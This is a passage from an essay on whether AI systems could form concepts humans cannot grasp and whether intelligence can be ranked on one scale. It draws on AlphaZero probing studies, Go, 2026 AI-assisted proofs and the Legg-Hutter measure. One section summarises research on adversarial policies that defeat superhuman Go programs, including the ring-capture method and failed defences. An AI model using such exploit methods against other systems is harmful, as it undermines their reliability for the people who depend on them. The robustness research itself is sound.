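Colin McGinn called this kind of limit "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp it. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In his view, we can't find that property by introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, or by examining the brain, which shows us tissue but not experiences. Nor can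 we infer it from what we observe in the brain, because further physical properties are enough to explain those observations.

McGinn argues that whether a mind can grasp something depends on both the type of mind and the topic. If he is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might understand something we can't, and might also be unable to grasp things we find easy.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks the limits of rats and monkeys don't imply limits for people, because the ability to create explanations came as a single jump. A simple calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but a computer that can run any program can, in principle, do whatever any other computer can. Deutsch thinks people have made a similar jump. Another mind could be faster or have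 more memory, but people can add speed and memory with technology. He considers belief in a world we could never explain equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

### What unlimited paper can't provide

Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing modeled computing on a person following rules with pencil and paper. With unlimited time and paper, that person could carry out any program a computer can run, so in principle a person can calculate anything a machine can.

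In practice, doing a machine's calculations by hand can take longer than a lifetime. By a rough count based on the size of its network, AlphaZero performs about 1.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position, in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need almost 500 years.

Paper can store the intermediate results of a long calculation, but a person may need to hold many of them in mind at once to see how they fit together. And after spending 500 years doing AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand, the person would know how it rated the position but not why. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word.

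Deutsch cares about explanations, which can leave out most of the steps in a calculation, and he doesn't claim that following a calculation is the same as understanding it. A meteorologist can explain the wind without tracking every molecule of air. But a short explanation may not always exist. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Some undiscovered principle may explain those moves, or there may be no explanation shorter than the list of moves itself.

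If the moves have no explanation, the machine doesn't understand them any better than we do, so it hasn't grasped an idea that we can't. A better candidate would be an explanation that takes 1,000 years to learn, or has too many parts for a human to remember. A machine might be able to use it when no person could. Deutsch would reply that people could enlarge their memories. If so, the answer depends on whether "people" means humans as they are now or humans with whatever additions they need.

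Turing's result also doesn't refute McGinn's claim about which concepts people can form, because it concerns only what they can calculate. The universality argument makes a permanent barrier less plausible, but it doesn't rule one out. Even without such a barrier, some ideas might take more time or memory than a person has.

### Human ideas in a self-taught machine

These limits would matter less if a machine that learned alone formed much the same concepts as people. AlphaZero is a good test because it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that human players use, such as whether a side still has both its bishops.

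The researchers wrote each concept as a formula, ran positions from human games through the network, and recorded the numbers each layer produced. They then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that would predict the concept in positions they had held back. If one worked, the layer contained that information in an easily readable form. They repeated this for more than 100 concepts, at every layer and at many stages of training.

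Many of the concepts were present in the network. Most were hard to find until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier to find. The network's valuations of the pieces also moved close to those in chess books, and it learned what pieces were worth before it learned much about king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, saw a similar order of learning in its games before he saw the other results.

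The match was only partial. As AlphaZero got stronger, its network's numbers at first predicted more accurately how the chess program Stockfish scored threats, but late in training they predicted this less accurately. Most of the patterns the researchers found in the later layers remained unexplained. A successful prediction also shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it to choose a move.

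AlphaZero and people also reached their openings by different routes. The earliest recorded human games nearly all begin with the same move, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves about equally and then narrowed them down. But separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed from one another. In one famous opening, the Ruy Lopez, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Four runs gave them these probabilities:

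| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

A difference between how AlphaZero and people play therefore needn't mean that machines think in a special way. AlphaZero's approach may be one of several good ones, and another training run might have settled on the human approach.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, see more evidence of divergence from human concepts. They studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In its early layers, their tests could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers, which they describe as "alien". By layer 15 of 18, it was usually between 50% and 65%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

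Human concepts may be hard to detect in a game-playing network's last layers even if the network has no concepts that are new to people. Those layers only have to produce a move, so they may discard information that earlier layers have already used. McGrath and colleagues considered this possibility for AlphaZero, along with the possibility that its later layers compute something outside the list of concepts the researchers tested. Testing only for human concepts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

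### Do different networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that AI models in general are becoming more alike. They found that as vision and language models grow, the distances they measure between things become more similar. If a vision model represents a photo of a cat as closer to one of a dog than to one of a bus, a language model tends to do the same with the photos' captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality, a hypothesis they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

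If this is right, a machine that learned alone might still arrive at concepts we would recognize. But some of the measured agreement came from how researchers calculated it. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each offer 100 chances of a high score, while two with 40 layers offer 1,600. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much agreement would arise by chance.

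According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward overall similarity mostly disappeared after the correction. Larger models still agreed more often about which items are neighbors, but not about how far apart they are. Suppose one model puts the cat 1 unit from the dog and 5 from the bus, and another puts it 1 unit from the dog and 50 from the bus. The dog is the cat's nearest neighbor in both models, but the overall arrangements are very different.

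Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation rather than a shared grasp of the same reality.

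These studies have a bigger limitation as evidence about machines that learn without human data. Their vision and language models learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, which may partly explain why the models agree. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. The human concepts found inside AlphaZero are better evidence, though they come from a single game.

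Even systems that behave identically may not have similar concepts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from the image-breeding website Picbreeder, and others had learned to draw the same pictures through standard training. The two groups had very different internal representations.

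The researchers call the conventionally trained networks "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured network, information that belongs together is split up, as if a network that draws a face had learned the left and right halves separately. In an entangled network, things that should be independent affect each other, so adjusting the mouth might also move an ear. The Picbreeder networks were much better organized.

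The open-ended search produced the networks that were easier to understand, which suggests that the way a system learns could affect how well people can understand it. But human visitors chose which images to breed, and a search without human guidance might not have the same effect. It is also unclear how far the result extends, because a network that draws one picture is very different from a system that proves theorems.

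### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct way to find out whether people can grasp a machine's idea is to try teaching it to them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They first had to find ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had found a good plan and a worse one, and recorded the network's activity, **z**, as it followed each. They then looked for a direction in that activity, **v**, for which

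**v** · **z**<sub>good</sub> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>worse</sub>

at each step of the plans, while keeping as many of the numbers in **v** as possible at zero. Each direction that met these conditions was a candidate concept, something that the better plan contained more of.

Two filters narrowed the list of candidate concepts. For the first, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's move in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

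Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
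| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but they hadn't thought to combine the two in this way.

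The study was small and had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd moves, although players at that level already do so routinely. The scores also don't measure how well anyone understood the concepts. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what two puzzles based on the same concept had in common, so a grandmaster could learn to apply an idea that nobody could put into words.

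The results support the view that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unforeseen ideas. They don't show whether it also has ideas that people could never learn, because the first filter would probably have removed them. The rejection of 97.6% of the candidates doesn't show that people can't learn most of its ideas, because many of those candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position.

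### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the best one that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, could find. If the best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100.

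The quality of play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the moves that did so scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterward, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

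Players could have improved by memorizing a program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways. They found that the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a position new to the players by move 21. It even improved immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorized sequence would not help. Memorization may have contributed to the improvement, but it can't explain all of it.

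The study can't establish that greater novelty caused the better play, and it measured quality by a machine's standards. Hughes and colleagues cite it for the claim that people can win more often against AlphaGo by studying its play, but the study compared moves in games between people and didn't test that claim. Professionals have learned something from these programs, but they may still understand only a small part of what makes the programs strong.

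Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented Go. If a machine chose its own problems, its ideas might be harder for us to learn, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from games.

### Proofs that arrive before the explanation

The mathematics of 2026 shows what happens when a machine's answer comes first. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made from polynomials, which take in several numbers and give out the same number of new ones. It held that if such a map is reversible close to every point, it must be reversible as a whole. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system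 Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It takes in x, y and z and gives out these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the map sends two different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it isn't reversible as a whole. A short calculation shows that it is reversible close to every point. Proof-checking software had confirmed the result by the end of the day.

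A day later, on his blog What's new, Terence Tao took up the still unanswered question of why the example worked (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). He wrote that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 terms would have to cancel out, but each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

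Others had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it using simpler tools. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Any of the three factors could have been the linear one, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Multiplication therefore can't be reversed in general, but it can be reversed near any pair whose polynomials share no root, once their scale is fixed. A small change to such a pair moves each root only slightly, so if you know roughly which pair you started with, you can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial.

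This gives the two properties that the counterexample needs, but in too many dimensions. Tao then restricts the pairs so that three coordinates describe them all. One kind of restriction works, and it leads back to the machine's formula. He could verify this step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, used a few simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction produces those numbers, though it relies on the step that still puzzles him. People can therefore come to understand a result in parts. Within a day or so, mathematicians had found an argument for a formula that had looked miraculous, and only one step of the argument still looked that way.

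Other results have taken more work to understand. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote that his colleague Dana Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely, with help from GPT-6 Astra and alongside several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By early November 2026 she was teaching it in two-hour talks, and Aaronson thought she probably understood it as well as anyone.

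In both cases, people used AI to help understand what AI had produced. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check several calculations. This gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can use tools to extend what they can understand. But these famous problems attracted some of the best mathematicians alive, and proofs that nobody managed to explain would be less likely to become the subject of a talk or a blog post.

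Less famous results may not get such attention. If AI produces proofs faster than experts can study them, some may go without a human explanation for years, even though any specialist with a free month could work one out.

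## Does thinking differently make a machine smarter?

A machine with ideas that nobody could follow would not necessarily be smarter than we are, because a mind can be far ahead of ours in one respect without being ahead overall. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) points out that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. No person could do that, yet nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people.

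Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. He expects machines to differ in the same way. People learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, a combination found in no animal, and he thinks they will also invent ways of thinking that don't exist in nature. He would call the results "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it.

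### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of this argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

They call an intelligence "familiar" if it works like ours and "strange" if it doesn't. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, but not necessarily better. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met because it shares no evolutionary history with ours. They expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

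They also criticize "human-level" intelligence as a standard for three reasons. It shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. It is vague, because nobody has settled how much each ability should count. And it may be unprincipled, because it favors whatever our species happens to do well. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but they rarely score lower for this on tests of general intelligence.

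The first complaint is the weakest. It was reasonable to change the test after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. People had assumed that anything that played brilliant chess would also think well about other subjects, but Deep Blue could only play chess. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on which abilities to measure.

### How the weights decide the winner

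Suppose two systems take the same three tests, each scored out of 100:

| | Proving theorems | Fixing software | Planning research | Average, equal weights | Average, theorems count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 76 |
| System B | 60 | 80 | 75 | 71.7 | 67 |

System B wins if all three tests count equally. System A wins if theorems count for 60% and the other tests for 20% each. The order changes when theorems count for about 43%, and we can't determine whether to go above or below that by studying the systems. A mathematics department could defend a higher weight for theorems, and a software company a lower one.

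The result depends on the type of formula as well as the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider formulas that give a low overall score to any system with a serious weakness, however strong it is elsewhere. If we judged each system by its worst result, B would win by 60 to 50. They conclude that for any plausible formula, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different answer.

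The ranking of real systems can also depend on what is tested. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, so a two-point lead may not mean much.

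Test designers also disagree about which subjects to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to measure the fields where the best models will matter most. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other designers do. Their approach makes sense for tracking the best models, but a government office choosing a model for its staff would have good reason to prefer a test that included its own work.

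### Is intelligence in the eye of the beholder?

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. They think the word is a label for a jumble of separate traits, such as planning, tool use and communication, that helped our ancestors survive. These traits usually occur together in people, so someone who shows one probably has the others, but assuming the same of an animal or a machine can mislead us.

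They also think we call something intelligent mainly when it surprises us. Once we can explain a behavior, we tend to stop calling it intelligent. California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent and looks clever. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars, which looks stupid. Freezing is a fixed response that usually protects them, because their natural predators notice movement.

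Examples such as AlphaGo's Move 37 call for care, because the move was surprising only relative to what professionals expected from a Go player. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol didn't depend on anyone's expectations. Even if people invented the label "intelligent", a system's ability to do a particular task can be a plain fact, but it is hard to combine many such facts into one ranking.

### A formula meant to be neutral

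The best-known attempt to rank all possible minds on one scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start with an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To avoid favoring human tasks, they include every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent π then gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

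Here μ stands for an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the reward from each environment by a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, then adds up the results. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

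The environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. They think an intelligent agent should expect the simple pattern, so the measure should reward agents for doing so.

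By this measure, Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can learn a little in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and weights each one by its simplicity, gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so people can only approximate the score.

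*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but the preference for simplicity makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. The paper calls this a bias toward agents that do well in simple environments. A hundred bits is about 12 typed characters, far too few to write the rules of Go in an ordinary programming language. Learning to play Go at a superhuman level would therefore barely change an agent's score.

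*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. That argument certainly has a gap. Even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. Most people would rather have a system that can cure a complicated disease than one that can continue a simple sequence.

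### The choice hidden in the formula

The length of a program also depends on its language. To measure complexity, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that determines how long each description is. If the machine had a built-in command for chess, the description of the game could be very short.

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and chess. The first machine needs 3 bits to describe the guessing game and 10 to describe chess. The second machine needs 10 bits for the guessing game and 3 for chess:

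| | Reward in guessing game | Reward in chess | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.125 |

Agent A looks far more intelligent on the first machine, and agent B on the second. The agents behave identically in both cases.

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine makes little difference to complexity. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program, which should be short for reasonable machines. But a small change in complexity can cause a large change in weight. In the example above, seven bits change the weight 128-fold.

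Hutter later helped prove how serious this problem can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment where the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0. The paper shows that a valid set of weights can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that chooses heaven then scores above 0.999 and any agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, however capable they are otherwise.

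"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, the ideal agent on one reference machine, can score close to zero on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure when another machine is used. The choice of machine matters because it determines how much weight each environment gets. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like on the right machine. The agent that does nothing would do well if the most heavily weighted environment permanently punished any agent that acted.

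Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would pick one to compare real systems. A flexible learner might well count as more intelligent than Deep Blue under any sensible machine. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard. The formula replaces a choice about which tasks matter with a more technical choice about how to describe them, and mathematics alone doesn't settle either.

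### A superhuman player that loses to a bad one

Minds can be hard to rank even within a single game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the superhuman Go program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional players. Each program practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

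The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked well only when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick, the next attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting the ring be captured. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

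The attackers played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so no ranking from best to worst can predict the winner of every match. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem:

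1. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. It stopped losing to the original attacker, but the researchers retrained that attacker until it won 92% of its games.
2. The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training against a succession of new attackers. Another attacker then beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman level of search, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.
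3. They built a Go program with a different type of neural network. It also lost to ring attacks.

People found the new attacks about as easy to defend against as the old one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it neither exploits them nor learns to fix them. If so, learning without human opponents helped these programs surpass people at Go but left them with a weakness that an amateur can avoid.

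KataGo is still good at Go, and its weakness matters mainly when an opponent is looking for one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a similar tendency to dismiss image-recognition programs because they can mistake a slightly altered picture of one thing for something completely different. People have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and we don't take these as proof that people lack general intelligence.

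### Leading models at ordinary work

Language models have much broader abilities than Go programs, but these abilities are also uneven. In July 2026, Claude Fable helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. That November, Epoch AI published a test of a newer version, Fable 5.2, and five other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

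Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

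*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, offers possible reasons why benchmark scores can be misleading. Designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do, instead of comparing systems with people. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test. The leading models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the gap between models and employees may not last long.

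These tests covered the work of one small organization, and many capable people would also fail to meet its standard at first. But other users see a similar pattern. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but he found that it still fell well behind people on parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

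### What if one system wins at everything?

"Smarter" still has a meaning, despite Kelly's claim that it has none. Suppose a third system scores 95 at proving theorems, 85 at fixing software and 80 at planning research. It beats both A and B on every test, so it comes first however we weight the tests. If a machine did better than people at everything they cared about, there would be little point in arguing over how to combine the scores.

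Kelly predicts that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do, citing an engineering rule that you can't optimize every dimension at once. The rule makes sense when resources are fixed. But a designer with more resources can sometimes improve everything together, which is why a modern laptop is faster than one from 1995 at nearly every task.

The usual definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, but these needn't matter much. Suppose a machine beats people by 10 points on 99 tasks and loses by 20 points on one. People would have the higher overall score only if that task counted for more than a third of the total.

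Someone still has to choose the tasks used to compare agents. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be ahead of another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the second one's, and another that does the reverse. One agent can therefore outperform another on every task only if the set of tasks is limited. People can reasonably limit the set to tasks they care about, but the set is then another human benchmark.

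*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter, treats general intelligence as a continuum. It uses the 2007 formula as inspiration, without trying to calculate anyone's score. It places artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

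The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this rule to keep the standard of human performance constant, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without such a limit, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

A machine that cleared this bar on virtually every task would rank first under almost any sensible weighting of the tasks. The continuum is less useful for comparing systems that fall short of that bar. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be well above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which is when the choice of weights matters most.

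### Do abilities come together?

Another reply is that scores on different AI tests tend to rise together. A model that is much better than its predecessor at mathematics is usually better at coding and science questions too. Psychologists have long noticed a similar pattern in people, and Legg and Hutter quote A. Jensen's description of intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". If abilities always rose and fell together, different ways of weighting them would usually rank machines in the same order.

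This helps explain why people can compare models from different years without much argument, but it is less helpful for comparing the best models of the same month. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were close overall, so a fairly small difference in their strengths was enough to change which one ranked higher.

The pattern may also depend on how developers build these models, since they train most of the leading ones on similar text, with similar methods, and aim for many of the same benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a related point about IQ tests, on which language models can score above the human average. In people, solving such puzzles may go with broader abilities, but the same need not be true of language models.

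Skill in one area might not predict skill in others for a system that learned without human data. KataGo, for example, plays Go well but can't write software. If an open-ended system made a discovery that astonished mathematicians, people would still need to test its other abilities separately.

### Power without general superiority

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Legg and Hutter's definition of overall intelligence "measures what matters for control", because when two agents have conflicting goals, the much more intelligent one will typically win. That is plausible when one side is better at everything relevant to the conflict. But KataGo lost to programs that amateurs could beat, because those programs were good at exploiting its weaknesses.

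A system therefore needn't be smarter than people overall to gain power over them or do serious harm. Desmond and Haslam note that in 2020 a virus with no notion of what people are effectively stopped them moving around the world. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw could give someone with limited access to a computer more control over it. A machine could be very good at finding such flaws and still fail every one of Epoch's tasks.

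Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee power. Kelly points out that physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Someone deciding whether to connect an AI system to a power grid needs to know what the system could do to the grid and whether anyone could stop it, and they couldn't learn that from a single intelligence score, even a perfectly fair one.

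## How can abilities be tested when nobody has named them?

The operators of a power grid could test an AI system only for the kinds of damage that somebody has thought of. Open-ended learning makes this problem worse, because its advocates want systems to develop abilities that nobody thought to ask for. If they succeed, their systems will be able to do things that no existing test covers.

People can notice an ability they weren't looking for if it leaves traces. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulated world, for example, food disappearing from the beach was a sign that agents had started going inland to eat. Several measures likewise look for signs that something new and useful has appeared, whatever it is.

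### Signs of something new

The statistics that Mark Bedau developed with Norman Packard in the 1990s assume that a useful innovation tends to last. Each component of an evolving population, such as a gene, has an activity count:

a<sub>i</sub>(t) = the number of time steps up to t in which component i was present

Suppose that after 1,000 steps one gene has a count of 900. It may have lasted because it was useful or because it was lucky. To find out which, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the world in which chance alone decides which individuals reproduce. The rates of birth, death and mutation stay the same. If genes in the shadow almost never pass 200, the gene that reached 900 probably helped its carriers. The researchers then track how many new genes pass 200 over time. In the hardest version of the test, either the variety of components or their average count must also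 keep growing.

These counts can show that a gene is useful without showing what it does. Geb, for example, passed the hardest version of the test but produced little that people found interesting. The method also needs separate parts that persist or disappear, and it isn't obvious what to count in a neural network whose parameters all change a little at every step.

POET, which evolves obstacle courses, has its own counter, called ANNECS, for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with an improved version of POET, Enhanced POET. A new course adds one to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far when POET creates it, and some walker later solves it. A near-copy of an old course adds nothing, because an earlier walker can already cross it. The original POET's count eventually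 leveled off, while Enhanced POET's was still rising when the run ended.

Enhanced POET also stopped relying on features that people had listed, such as the height of the stumps, to decide whether a course was new. Instead, it runs all the walkers on each course and compares their rankings:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
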